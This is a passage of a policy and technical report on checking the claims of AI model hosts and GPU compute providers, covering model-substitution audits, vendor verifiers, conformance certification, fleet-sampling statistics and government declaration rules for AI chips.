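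The seller also has to accept a seed and reveal how it generates the noise, except at temperature zero, where there is no noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of a BF16 model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the eight-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an old version of the chat template, the fixed text that an engine wraps around each message. They thought this probably explained much of the deviation for those two hosts.

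A spot check like this catches honest mistakes well, but a dishonest seller could evade it by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero and saving money on the rest.

### Audits for substituted models

Replacing the whole model is a bigger change and usually easier to detect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial services using LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. To measure its error rate, they set up three endpoints that served the claimed model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution in 3% of tests on the first group and missed the substitution in 5% of tests on the second. A statistical test of whether two sets of answers came from the same source missed it in 19%.

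If the 3% rate also holds for real services, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 11, so most of the mismatches are probably real. Two services sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. That substitution would save a seller a lot of money. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as a "GPT-5-mini" that resembled GPT-5. A seller would have no obvious reason to make that switch deliberately, so a routing mistake or an error by LLMmap seems more likely.

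A benchmark can miss even a crude substitution if the two models score similarly on it. The model that one service called "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B score 44.6% and 42.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics.

Sellers can also substitute only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an eight-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the eight-bit version, a statistical comparison flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest seller's answers.

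*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of answers an auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, q is the chance that the test recognises such an answer, and δ is the accepted risk that it recognises none. If a seller swaps 10% of answers, the test recognises half of those, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, m is about 60. So few answers would probably not be enough, because when the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, up to 3% of the answers still looked suspicious. At that rate, 60 answers would produce about two false signals and three real ones, so the auditor would need a much larger sample to distinguish a swap from a false alarm. The test's ability to detect a four-bit version also varied with the prompts and the model.

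Honest sellers also add noise to the answers through undocumented settings, such as a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore looks for answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. A substitute model adds a few of these, whereas a changed setting shifts all the answers slightly. The company reports that its test detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers, although it created the substitutions itself.

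Auditors of closed models also struggle to get reference answers that certainly came from the genuine model. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, covered 16 endpoints and collected its reference answers through OpenRouter, with the provider fixed for each model. If one of those providers had served the wrong model, the audit would have used that model's answers as the reference.

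### Tests by the developers of open models

Developers have their own reason to check the companies that host their models, because a badly run copy makes the model look bad. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of its Kimi K2 models and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. The requests involve tool calls, which are structured instructions that a model writes to use another program, such as a search engine.

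One score shows whether the hosted model calls a tool at the same times as the official one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Moonshot checks hosts of its K2 model by comparing their tool calls with the official model's. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the host's calls that the official model also made, with recall, the share of the official model's calls that the host also made. Even a perfect copy would score below 100%, because the model's outputs are partly random. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% against itself on the September version of K2, so the company accepts any F1 score above 80%. It also measures the percentage of calls with a valid format.

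In November 2025, ten of 12 outside hosts of that version passed on F1. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 70% and 51%. Groq's calls were all in a valid format, while four hosts that passed on F1 had only 72% or 73% valid calls. Moonshot also tested the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, which produced 76% and 73% valid calls, so those four hosts may have been running a standard engine. Genuine hardware can still run badly configured software. Chutes, which tests its miners' GPUs for speed and memory, fell short on another model, K2 Thinking.

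Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits when its competitors score badly. It has published half of the test requests, which lets anyone repeat that part of the test but also lets hosts tune their systems to it.

Its successor, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, has six tests. The first checks that a host enforces the right settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the earlier complaints. Another uses long mathematical answers because, according to Kimi, short tests can miss the damage from low precision. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also lets hosts test new models before release, so they can fix faults before customers find them.

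Developers also make mistakes with their own models. Karvonen and colleagues note that in 2025 a bug in Anthropic's service sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much an honest deployment can deviate. An engineer ran the genuine K2 weights on vLLM and put them through Moonshot's test. The official service had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's copy made 218.

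The engineer found three faults. vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the customer's text instead. It also turned empty messages into stray code inside the prompt, and it discarded tool calls whose names differed slightly from the expected form. After Moonshot corrected the chat template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and F1 reached 84%, the same as Moonshot's own average.

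Another 318 calls were still invalid. Some were for tools the customer hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with an extra component that vLLM lacked. A host could therefore declare its engine and weights truthfully and still do worse than the official service. An outsider who saw only the first result, about a sixth of the expected tool calls, could easily have concluded that the host was serving a different model.

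## Self-assessment, certification and outside audit

Most customers won't run tests like these and are more likely to look for a mark, meaning a logo, label or certificate that a provider can display after meeting an organisation's requirements. Some marks involve an inspector visiting the building, while others are based on a checklist that the provider fills in about itself and someone then reads.

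### How a platform gets the Kubernetes AI mark

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, launched a certification for AI platforms in November 2025. CNCF (2025) describes the requirements as a minimum set of capabilities for running widely used AI software. The aim is for a job written for one certified platform to run on the others as well.

SourcePulse's *k8s-ai-conformance by cncf* summarises the certification procedure. A vendor's platform must already meet the general Kubernetes standard. The vendor then completes a checklist, collects public evidence for its answers and submits everything to a public repository, where CNCF reviews it. The certificate covers one product in one configuration and lasts a year. Rafay, a vendor with a certified platform, also says in *Why CNCF Kubernetes AI Conformance Matters* (2026) that vendors must recertify every year.

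Each item on the checklist is either a MUST or a SHOULD, with space for the vendor's status, evidence and notes. *Advancing Kubernetes AI Conformance*, by Kuo, Tang and Fahlandt, shows part of the version for Kubernetes 1.35. One accelerator item, a MUST, begins "Support DRA APIs". DRA is Dynamic Resource Allocation, the method that gives each device its own record. The item on managing drivers begins "Provide a verifiable mechanism" and is a SHOULD, so a platform can get the mark without it. That could change, since requirements start as a SHOULD and may later become a MUST, according to Sabbour and Zhang's *AI Conformant Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) clusters*.

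Sabbour and Zhang, who work on Microsoft's Kubernetes service, also list the requirements for version 1.34. For example, a platform must be able to start all parts of a training job together, add GPU machines when demand rises, and report each accelerator's temperature and power use. It must also keep one customer's job from using another's GPU without permission.

Providers' evidence for their own claims can be quite detailed. Oracle, for example, published instructions for testing whether its platform isolates accelerators, starting with how to create a cluster with A10 GPUs. Any customer can repeat the test, so it is much better evidence than a ticked box on a form, though it still comes from the company whose platform is being tested.

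Vendors sometimes claim the mark shows more than this. Mirantis' *Clusters deployed by k0rdent are now Certified Kubernetes AI Conformant* calls the certificate "independent confirmation" that every cluster the company's software creates is reliable for AI work. CNCF reviewed the submission, but Mirantis chose the setup and supplied the evidence.

The mark also covers only what a platform can do, not which chips a customer receives. None of the requirements Sabbour and Zhang list depends on the GPU model. The provider in Sofia could run a conformant cluster on eight A100s, bill for H200s, and still answer every item on the checklist truthfully.

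### Whether automated tests have replaced self-assessment

CNCF (2026) reported that the number of certified platforms grew from 18 in November 2025 to 31 in March 2026. It also said that the programme would move beyond self-assessment during 2026, with automated tests and a "Verify Conformance Bot", to prove that clusters were ready for AI "rather than just labeled as such".

This doesn't seem to have happened yet. Google's *Kubernetes goes AI-First* (2026) reported in April that the community was still adding automated tests. In September, Cozystack (2026), which makes an open-source cloud platform, announced that CNCF had accepted its self-assessment for version 1.35. In October, Muñoz and Goyal's *From Working Group to SIG Architecture* (2026) reported that the programme now had a permanent home. That may help, because automated tests are code, and Kuo and colleagues explain that the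 temporary working group that started the programme couldn't own code.

A bot wouldn't necessarily make the mark independent. The older Kubernetes programme has had one since around version 1.18, and it checks submissions automatically, according to CNCF (2022). If the AI programme's bot works the same way, it should catch missing files and failed tests, but the vendor will still choose which cluster to test.

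Customers may benefit more from the test program itself. The command that Kuo and colleagues show can run against any cluster the user can access, so customers could test the cluster they actually rent. A failure would be hard for the provider to dismiss.

Industry analysts also raised concerns about NVIDIA when the programme launched. TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts* reports that Steven Dickens of HyperFrame Research asked how CNCF would bring NVIDIA into the programme. CNCF's technology chief replied that NVIDIA's staff attended meetings, but that the company had no Kubernetes service like the ones being certified. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk was worried about NVIDIA's proprietary CUDA software, and asked what CNCF was doing to keep one company from owning the basics of AI computing. CUDA limits portability, since a program written for it may not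 run on another maker's chips even if both platforms are certified, but this has little to do with whether vendors fill in the checklist honestly.

### Where Gaia-X requires an outside body

Gaia-X has four grades: Standard Compliance, which is the minimum, and Labels 1 to 3. Label 1 adds requirements such as data protection under EU law. Label 2 adds manual verification by an outside assessment body, and Label 3 is only for providers with headquarters in the EU.

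The outside body doesn't check everything, though. The table shows what Gaia-X required for some of the relevant subjects in its October 2025 rules.

| Subject | Standard Compliance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the service and its resources | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration |
| General location of data processing | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration |
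| Management of equipment and software | Declaration | Declaration | Certification | Certification |
| Physical security | Declaration | Declaration | Certification | Certification |
| Control of changes to systems | Declaration | Declaration | Certification | Certification |
| Keeping customers' data in the EU or the wider European Economic Area | No requirement | No requirement | Certification that customers have this option | Certification that this applies to all data |
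| Energy efficiency | No requirement | Declaration | Certification | Certification |

Even at Level 3, the provider can describe its own hardware and location without an outside check. The rule about keeping data in Europe requires certification, but a note allows the provider to make a declaration instead until Gaia-X accredits an outside entity. Certification would confirm only that the data stays in Europe, not whether it is in Sofia or Madrid. The provider's declaration is also still enough for energy efficiency, because Gaia-X recognises only one standard.

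The requirement on managing equipment comes closest to the rest of the Sofia declaration. At the lower levels, the provider describes its own procedures for putting hardware into service, retiring it, and keeping an inventory, which must record the version of each piece of software and the equipment it runs on. At Level 2, an assessor examines these procedures on site under a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or C5, a German government catalogue of cloud security requirements.

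An assessor might therefore see an inventory entry for driver 580.95.05 on the Sofia machine. However, Gaia-X lets a provider reuse an existing certificate for every requirement where the rules list that certificate's standard. For cybersecurity, it also accepts company-wide measures in place of a separate assessment of each service. So a provider may have a valid Level 2 label even though no assessor has looked at the servers behind the service a customer is buying.

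### What security certificates cover

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, runs a public registry called STAR, which has two levels of assessment. At Level 1, the provider answers a questionnaire about its security controls and publishes the answers. At Level 2, an outside auditor assesses the provider against the alliance's catalogue of controls, usually together with an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit. A customer who knows only that a provider is listed in STAR therefore can't tell whether an outside auditor has assessed it.

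ISO 27001 is a standard for how an organisation manages information security. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard includes controls for keeping an inventory of assets, managing configurations and approving changes, so the auditor has good reason to ask for hardware and software records. But the auditor examines only a sample of these records, and the certificate gives only the scope of the audit, not a list of GPUs.

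In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls, such as those over who can access its systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. The report includes the company's own description of its infrastructure and software, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that description is fair. The description is usually too general to identify the cards that a particular customer rented.

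Neither audit is designed to catch a false sales claim. Suppose a provider accurately records its H100s in its inventory but sells them as H200s. An auditor who compares the inventory with the racks will find no discrepancy. The false claim is in the price list, which an information security auditor has little reason to read.

A large customer could commission an audit whose scope includes the provider's claim, for example "every GPU billed as an H200 between January and June was an H200". The auditor would then have to compare invoices with machines. Customers who can't commission an audit can at least read the scope and dates of an existing one before relying on it.

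### Auditing a fleet of GPUs

Suppose a provider declares 20,000 H200s in 2,500 servers. A thorough audit of that claim might go as follows.

1. The provider hands over a list of every GPU, with its device identifier, server, building, driver and firmware. The auditor records a hash of the list so that the provider can't quietly edit it later.
2. The auditor checks that the list is complete by picking servers on the data-centre floor and looking them up, and by comparing the list with purchase and electricity records.
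3. The auditor chooses GPUs at random from the list.
4. The auditor visits the chosen servers and confirms that they are where the list puts them. If the cards support hardware attestation, the auditor compares their signed identifiers with the list.
5. The auditor runs benchmarks and memory tests on the chosen cards, using fresh random data and filling all the cards in a server at the same time.
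6. The auditor compares the list with the one from the previous audit. Every replaced card or new driver should have a matching entry in the provider's change records.

The completeness check matters most to a regulator. Customers worry that a provider has fewer H200s than it declared, but a provider near the American export threshold has a reason to declare fewer than it has. Sampling from the declared list cannot reveal machines that the provider left off it.

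Akash's provider audit is much simpler, but it is one of the few with a published procedure. A reviewer checks benchmarks that the provider ran on its own machine. The provider must declare every GPU model it offers, along with each model's memory size and type of connection. It must also say whether its machines are in a data centre, an office or a home, and which company hosts them.

The weak point is that the provider controls much of the testing. It edits the file that specifies the benchmark job, including how many GPUs the job uses, so a provider with 40 GPUs could presumably test only eight. It can request the audit only after every test has passed, and it can fix a fault and run the job again. The reviewer therefore sees a successful run but may not learn how many failures came before it. The published steps don't include a site visit, a random choice of machines or a review of change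 records.

Akash's procedure also has some good features. The request is public, so customers can see what the provider submitted. The provider must keep the job running until the reviewer finishes, so the reviewer can inspect a live machine and not just a saved page. For a small provider with one server, this may be about as much auditing as anyone will pay for.

### How many GPUs to test

Testing all 20,000 cards would be expensive, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share p of the cards is misdescribed, the chance that n randomly chosen cards are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance c of finding at least one misdescribed card, the auditor needs

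n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1% and c = 95%, the answer is 298.1, so the auditor has to test 299 cards.

| Share of cards misdescribed | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Once a fleet is large, its size hardly affects how many cards the auditor needs to check, and the same 299 are enough for 20,000 GPUs or 200,000. A smaller fleet requires somewhat fewer, for example about 258 if 10 cards out of 1,000 are wrong. At the median price in Sarı's catalogue, renting 299 H200s for an hour would cost about $1,400, though visiting them would cost a lot more.

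If all 299 sampled cards pass, the auditor has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the fleet's cards are misdescribed, but a fleet of 20,000 could still include almost 200 misdescribed GPUs. This may be fine for a regulator who wants to know the total capacity, but it's less reassuring to a customer who rents eight cards, since all eight could be among the misdescribed ones.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks cards independently. GPUs usually come eight to a server, and a provider that substitutes H100s will probably do it a whole server at a time. The auditor would therefore do better to test one card in each of about 280 servers, which keeps the chance of finding a substitution at 95% if 1% of the servers are wrong. Testing every card in 38 servers would be more convenient and would give a sample of 304 cards, but the chance would fall to 32%.

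The tests are also imperfect. If a test detects only 80% of misdescribed cards, the required sample rises from 299 to 373. False alarms are a bigger problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest cards would produce about three false alarms in a sample of 299, roughly as many as there are misdescribed cards in the sample. The auditor therefore needs a different kind of check for flagged cards, such as inspecting the hardware.

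### When the provider controls the sample

The formula does not hold if the provider chooses which GPUs are checked. A provider with 200 wrong GPUs out of 20,000 can offer 299 good ones, or even 10,000, and the chance of detection is zero.

A provider can get the same result less openly by saying that some machines are unavailable. Suppose it reports that 1,000 of its 20,000 cards are under repair or busy with a customer's job, and all 200 wrong cards are among them. About 15 of the 299 chosen cards will be unavailable. If the auditor replaces those 15 with available cards, the audit can't find any of the wrong cards. The auditor should keep the original 15 in the sample, return to test them later, and report any that remain untested.

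Advance notice is just as damaging. A random sample of 299 contains only about three of the 200 wrong cards on average, so a provider that learns the selection a day early can usually pass by replacing about three cards. The auditor should therefore announce each choice as late as possible, ideally once on site.

In remote tests, a provider could also send several tests to the same good card under different names. The auditor can prevent this with signed device identifiers or simultaneous memory tests, as with the eight cards in Sofia.

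### Who pays the auditor

For most security certificates, as on Akash, the provider chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Akash's draft rules try to counter this with bonds, but in an ordinary audit the main deterrents are the risks of damaging the auditor's reputation and losing accreditation.

CNCF has a similar conflict of interest. Under a board resolution, CNCF (2025) lets its members use the mark on products that meet the requirements. The programme's leaders work for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which also have certified platforms. These companies know the subject well, and the conflict doesn't mean that CNCF approves bad submissions. Publishing the evidence also helps, since competitors have the skill and motive to point out false answers.

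Someone other than the provider could pay for the audit. For example, a marketplace could charge every provider a fee and assign the auditors itself, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a particular provider. It could also have a second auditor repeat a few of the tests without warning.

Customers can hire their own auditor if the contract allows it. For services that handle personal data, Gaia-X requires providers to define the customer's audit rights, including which auditors the customer may choose and who pays. An audit would cost far too much for someone renting eight GPUs for a month, but a group of customers could share one.

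### How long a result stays true

An audit describes the machines on the day of the test, but the certification mark usually lasts much longer. If a provider replaces 2% of its cards every month for ordinary reasons such as faults and upgrades, about a fifth of the fleet will have changed within a year of the audit.

A yearly certificate is reasonable evidence about a building, weaker evidence about the cards in it and very weak evidence about the software, which can change within hours.

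Customers should also check which rules a mark refers to. According to Gaia-X, a label records the version of the rules behind it and its issue and expiry dates. This is useful because providers can remain qualified under the old rules for up to 12 months after a revision takes effect. Akash's published audit procedure gives no expiry date.

Spreading the tests over the year would help keep a result up to date. An auditor could test 25 randomly chosen cards each month, 300 in total, for about the same rent as a single large test. A provider that misdescribed 1% of its fleet all year would still have a 95% chance of being caught. If it did so for only one month, the chance would be 22%, though it could not know in advance which cards the auditor would pick.

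## What rules can rest on a provider's declaration

Auditors and certifiers mostly serve providers and their customers. Governments also want compute providers to help enforce rules on the people who rent the machines.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that compute providers could check identities, keep records and turn away some customers on a government's behalf, as airlines and banks already do. Developers often rent the tens of thousands of accelerators that an advanced model needs, so the provider can see activity that a government can't. Governments now learn about much of that activity from AI companies' own reports, which may be unreliable because the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results.

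One proposal gives compute providers four roles. They would secure models and data against theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some properties of their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers could do much of this with data they already collect for billing. From that data, a provider can probably work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job took. It can't currently tell what data the model was trained on without reading the customer's code and files.

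All four roles assume that the provider's own reports are accurate. If a provider's records list A100s as H100s, any estimate of a customer's computing based on hours and card names will be about three times too high. Heim and colleagues count companies that mainly supply themselves, such as Meta, as compute providers, so that nobody can escape the rules by calling a training run internal. But the government then gets the provider's and the customer's reports from the same company, so neither is an independent check on the other.

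### What governments ask companies to declare

Four measures, as they stood in early December 2026, give an idea of how much weight governments put on declarations.

| Measure | Who declares | What they declare | Who checks | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reports on large clusters | Companies acquiring them | Plans for the next six months, then answers to questions | BIS, for completeness | Proposed in 2024, with no sign of a final rule |
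| US remote-access rule | Data centres, to their hardware suppliers | Who owns or controls their customers | The supplier, then BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US Chip Security Act | Companies exporting advanced chips | Where the chips are, or an inventory | The Commerce Department | Part of a defence bill that Congress has not passed |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute, training time and energy use | The European Commission's AI Office | In force, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 |

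The cluster proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), applied to machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in BF16, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s. A company would notify BIS by email each quarter and then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS would return incomplete answers for correction within 14 days.

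Nothing in that procedure tests whether a complete answer is true. BIS could have included such a test, since the Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, allows inspections of premises and sworn testimony. It is also odd that every topic on the list for BIS's questions concerns models, since President Biden's executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of each cluster.

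President Trump scrapped that order in January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reported. The policy database AGORA lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text collected in November 2024. There is no sign of a final rule since.

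Under BIS's remote-access rule, a company that ships advanced chips to a foreign data centre must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. According to National Law Review, a data centre that can't or won't provide enough information raises a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, saying that suppliers will be presumed to know of a prohibited use. A supplier also can't safely accept an implausible answer, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

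The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that support suggests BIS thought it needed the bill. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not define "remote access".

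The Chip Security Act has become less strict about evidence as it has moved through Congress. The version introduced in May 2025 required a location-verification mechanism on every covered chip before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to install tracking technology and let existing business practices count as a security mechanism, although its backers still called it a location-verification bill.

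Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version of the bill now before Congress requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If inventory monitoring can mean a list that the operator compiles, a declaration will satisfy the law, whereas the first draft required evidence from the chip. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) had reported in November that the Trump administration was engaging with lawmakers on the bill but had not endorsed it.

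Before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the US would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring GPUs. The software was originally optional, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would stop smuggling, since an operator could decline it. It now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but the company has not disclosed any penalties.

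The Sofia machine would get the weaker version of this check. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software includes cryptographic attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but only reads ordinary monitoring data from Hopper cards such as the H200. That data comes from a program on a server the operator controls. NVIDIA also hasn't explained how it will establish location during an audit.

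In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops the model, which may own no GPUs. The provider's technical documentation must include the computing used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, according to SpringLex's *Annex 11*. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires the documentation to list relevant software and firmware versions. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks.

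*Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission, describes two ways to estimate the number. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The other method works from the model itself, and a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. With 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that would take about 65 days. An official who has both the model and hardware figures can check whether they agree. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that developers must keep records of the method they used. But a developer that rents its GPUs relies on the compute provider's declaration for the chip's name, and therefore its peak speed.

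In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK relied on self-reported compute figures and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

### What a self-declared label is worth

A provider can declare a label such as "8x H200, Sofia" with almost no effort or expense. Most objections to such labels, and some arguments for them, are based on this.

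A label covers only the machines that the provider chose to mention. An operator near the American threshold could describe 700 H200s accurately and leave out another 300 at the same site. But if a rule requires a complete list, any unlisted machine is a violation, and an inspector who finds one doesn't need to prove what it was used for.

Other records can help reveal undeclared chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A US bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. An H200 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 50 megawatts could run about 35,000 of them.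 An operator who reported that much power but declared only 5,000 cards would need to explain the difference.

Labels also go out of date. Rules usually deal with this by requiring updates, and the American measures include some such requirements. Under the cluster proposal, a company that had filed a report would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to declare, if that was the case. The remote-access rule covers chips that are already installed if the operator later starts using them for a restricted customer. Even an old label has some use if it is dated. If a customer discovers A100s in March, the January label records what the provider had promised.

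Loose wording is easier to fix. "A100" covers two memory sizes, and "BF16" doesn't specify what the inference engine does to the weights after loading them. The cluster proposal was also loose, because it counted operations per second without naming a number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in eight bits as in 16, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would be below the threshold if regulators counted 16-bit operations and above it if they counted eight-bit ones.

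The remote-access rule avoids this by using "total processing performance", which multiplies the speed in trillions of operations a second by the operation's bit length. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, so the limit of 12 million comes to roughly 750 cards. The monthly reports that some companies must file under the same rule include the product name, stock number, performance score and quantity, which is more exact than Gaia-X's GPU description. Standard terms like these make declarations comparable, so a regulator can spot outliers.

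The lie a customer fears may also be irrelevant to a regulator. H100s and H200s have the same performance score, so swapping one for the other changes nothing under the export rule. But an A100 scores only about 5,000, so an operator who labelled H200s as A100s could give a restricted customer about 2,400 cards and still appear to be under the limit. The customer would actually receive over three times the permitted computing power.

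A false label looks the same as an honest one. The best argument for using labels anyway is that a precise, signed falsehood is much easier to punish than a vague advertisement, and in the US it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency. But punishment still depends on somebody discovering the falsehood, as the calculations about Akash's bonds illustrated. A label can deter fraud if providers are occasionally tested without notice, but otherwise it relies on their honesty.

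A label is most useful to providers who misstate their hardware. An owner of real H200s can win customers by letting them run a benchmark, but an owner of A100s who claims to have H200s has to rely on the label. If a label brings a reward or an exemption, people without the hardware will claim it, as io.net found. Penalties may never reach them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and the article adds that the shell companies then disappear.

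An honest provider has little reason to withhold a statement that takes an hour to prepare, so a refusal is informative, and the remote-access rule treats it that way. BIS estimated that its cluster reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year and expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. A refusal is informative only if lying is no safer than refusing, so someone has to check at least a few of the answers.

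Finally, an accurate label doesn't show what a machine is used for. The same eight H200s could be used to analyze X-rays or help design a weapon. The remote-access rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Companies must file to use this exclusion, but no description of the GPUs could confirm that they are used only for that purpose.

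Hardware does limit how much computation a customer can do, though. Running at full speed in BF16 all year, the Sofia machine could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate it would need 40 years to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator worried about the largest training runs can therefore ignore small providers without knowing anything about their customers, as long as the declared capacity is right and the machines aren't part of a bigger network.

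### Declared and undeclared computing

When the parties are rival states, the central difficulty is that one of them may leave machines out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides treaty verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and establish that there are no undeclared uses. The paper limits this to large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months.

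Suppose a treaty bans training above a certain size without safety tests, and a country declares a data centre with 10,000 H200s and lists its training runs. To verify the declared uses, inspectors check that the listed runs produced the listed models, for example by repeating parts of the runs, and that the models pass the tests.

To find undeclared uses, inspectors first have to account for all of the data centre's time. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the listed runs account for only 70% of that, the remaining 30% is nearly 10²⁵ operations, almost enough to train another model above the EU's threshold. The chips may have been idle or broken, but the country has to show that they were. Inspectors must then look for data centres that aren't on the list, and for large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

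A declaration is useful because it gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove. Without one, a state can come up with an explanation for whatever inspectors find. If it has declared 10,000 chips and six training runs, inspectors can use electricity bills or testimony from former employees to show that the declaration is false.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Any one layer, if fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several together would let each compensate for weaknesses in the others.

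| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
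| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | Can fit existing chips | Needs new sensors and probably separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
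| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence with their own methods | A state may be able to do it alone | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. American lawmakers are already trying one of them, whistleblowing, for export controls. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed by the Senate in May 2026, that would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. Such rewards can expose violations that providers would never disclose on a label, since secretly moving thousands of GPUs takes many people who could report it.

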